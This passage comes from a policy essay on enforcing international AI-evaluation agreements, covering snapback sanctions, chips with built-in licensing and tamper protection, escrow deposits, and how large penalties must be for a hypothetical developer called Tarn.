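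Iran, Russia and China reject the result. They argue that the Europeans had not kept their side of the agreement or completed its procedure for settling disputes, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with any remaining restrictions. The European governments and the United States consider the sanctions binding. Snapback could restore the sanctions in law without a vote, but each government still decides whether to enforce them. Russia and China, two of the countries best placed to help Iran avoid sanctions, refuse to enforce them. The penalty also led Iran to abandon an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had only just made with the IAEA, on 9 September.

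The European governments waited for years after Iran first exceeded the agreement's limits, and acted only 51 days before their right to do so was due to expire. They probably waited partly because the rule restored every earlier UN sanction at once, which is a drastic response to anything short of a major breach. A snapback for AI evaluation could increase the penalty in steps. Tarn's government might lose access to the other members' results after one refused test, and lose a tariff exemption or permission to import chips after a second. The evaluation agreement should say that a party that has left can't trigger the snapback. The snapback would also need a deadline shorter than 30 days to influence Tarn before a launch two weeks away.

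### Rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips that could apply a penalty automatically. Each chip would have a guarantee processor, a separate component that could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. In one design, the chips would also need an operating licence. If each licence lasted 30 days and the institute had to confirm its access before every renewal, Tarn's chips would stop working within a month of a refusal, without a court ruling or a vote.

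Stopping every chip would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so the rule might block only large training runs. A bigger problem is that chips can't detect most of what evaluators need to know. A processor could detect a training run above a certain size, but not whether Tarn had let the evaluators question an engineer. Someone would have to report that, and that person would then have the power to switch off another country's computers.

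Rival governments would worry about hidden weaknesses in a chip's security design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Each bloc could design the physical enclosure for the other's chips, because it would want that enclosure to be hard to open.

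Inspectors would also test perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Testing at this rate is useful against secret training, which takes a great many chips, but less useful against model theft, which might take only one compromised chip. Governments would also have to keep track of the powerful chips manufacturers have already sold without this equipment. Hardware enforcement is therefore a plan for some future agreement and can't support the trials under way now.

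### Deposits

A deposit is simpler. Tarn pays a sum to a neutral holder when the trial begins, gets it back with interest if it gives the agreed access, and loses it if it refuses. Nobody has to sue Tarn to collect, and the holder can act within days.

The deposit need not be large. In the earlier repeated game, the promise failed if the rival took seven quarters to respond, because cheating was then worth 30.9 and honesty only 30. Honesty would be the better choice again if Tarn lost a deposit of 2 when the breach came to light, which is less than the 3 it earns in one honest quarter. A deposit also costs an honest developer little. If Tarn could earn 8% on $100 million elsewhere and the account pays 4%, a one-year deposit costs it $4 million, whereas it loses the whole $100 million if it refuses.

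The test for forfeiture has to be clear enough for the holder to check easily, such as whether evaluators had working access within five days of the due date, rather than whether Tarn cooperated fully. A fund for evaluating other developers would be a better recipient of the forfeited money than the institute, which shouldn't profit from declaring a breach. The holder should keep the full sum until the last report is out, because returning it in stages would leave Tarn with little to lose near the end.

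### Would strong penalties keep developers away?

A developer that can choose whether to join may refuse if the penalties are severe. It may worry less about being penalized for cheating than about being penalized for an honest mistake or by an unfair evaluator. If joining is worth $20 million to the developer and there is a 5% chance that it will pay a penalty it doesn't deserve, any penalty above $400 million makes joining a loss on average. But the penalty must also be large enough to deter the developer from refusing a test. If refusing would gain it $100 million and half of all refusals lead to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

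A penalty between $200 million and $400 million would therefore work. But if the chance of an undeserved penalty rises to 15%, Tarn won't accept more than about $133 million, and no penalty is both large enough to deter a refusal and small enough for Tarn to join. Clearer definitions of a breach, a few days to correct a mistake and a neutral judge would lower this risk for an honest developer, so negotiators should settle these before they argue about the amount.

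Scholars of treaties disagree about how much penalties matter. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most violations occur because terms are ambiguous or states lack the capacity to comply, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because their agreements ask little of them. They argued that deeper cooperation makes cheating more tempting and so requires stronger enforcement. Help and discussion would probably suit a six-week pilot, but a regime that could hold back a developer's best model would probably need stronger enforcement.

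Penalties may deter participation when only participants face them. The EU can fine a developer whether or not it has signed the code of practice, so Tarn can't avoid the fine by staying out of the code. Signing may even help, since the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have offered a larger reward by giving developers a defence against some lawsuits if state-approved private bodies certified their models. This could attract careful developers, but it could also protect a careless one if the certifier was lenient.

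A first trial could therefore combine a modest deposit and prompt publicity with a law that applies to every developer in the market. Tarn could still avoid that law by withholding its models from the market, but would be more likely to do so in a small country than in the EU.
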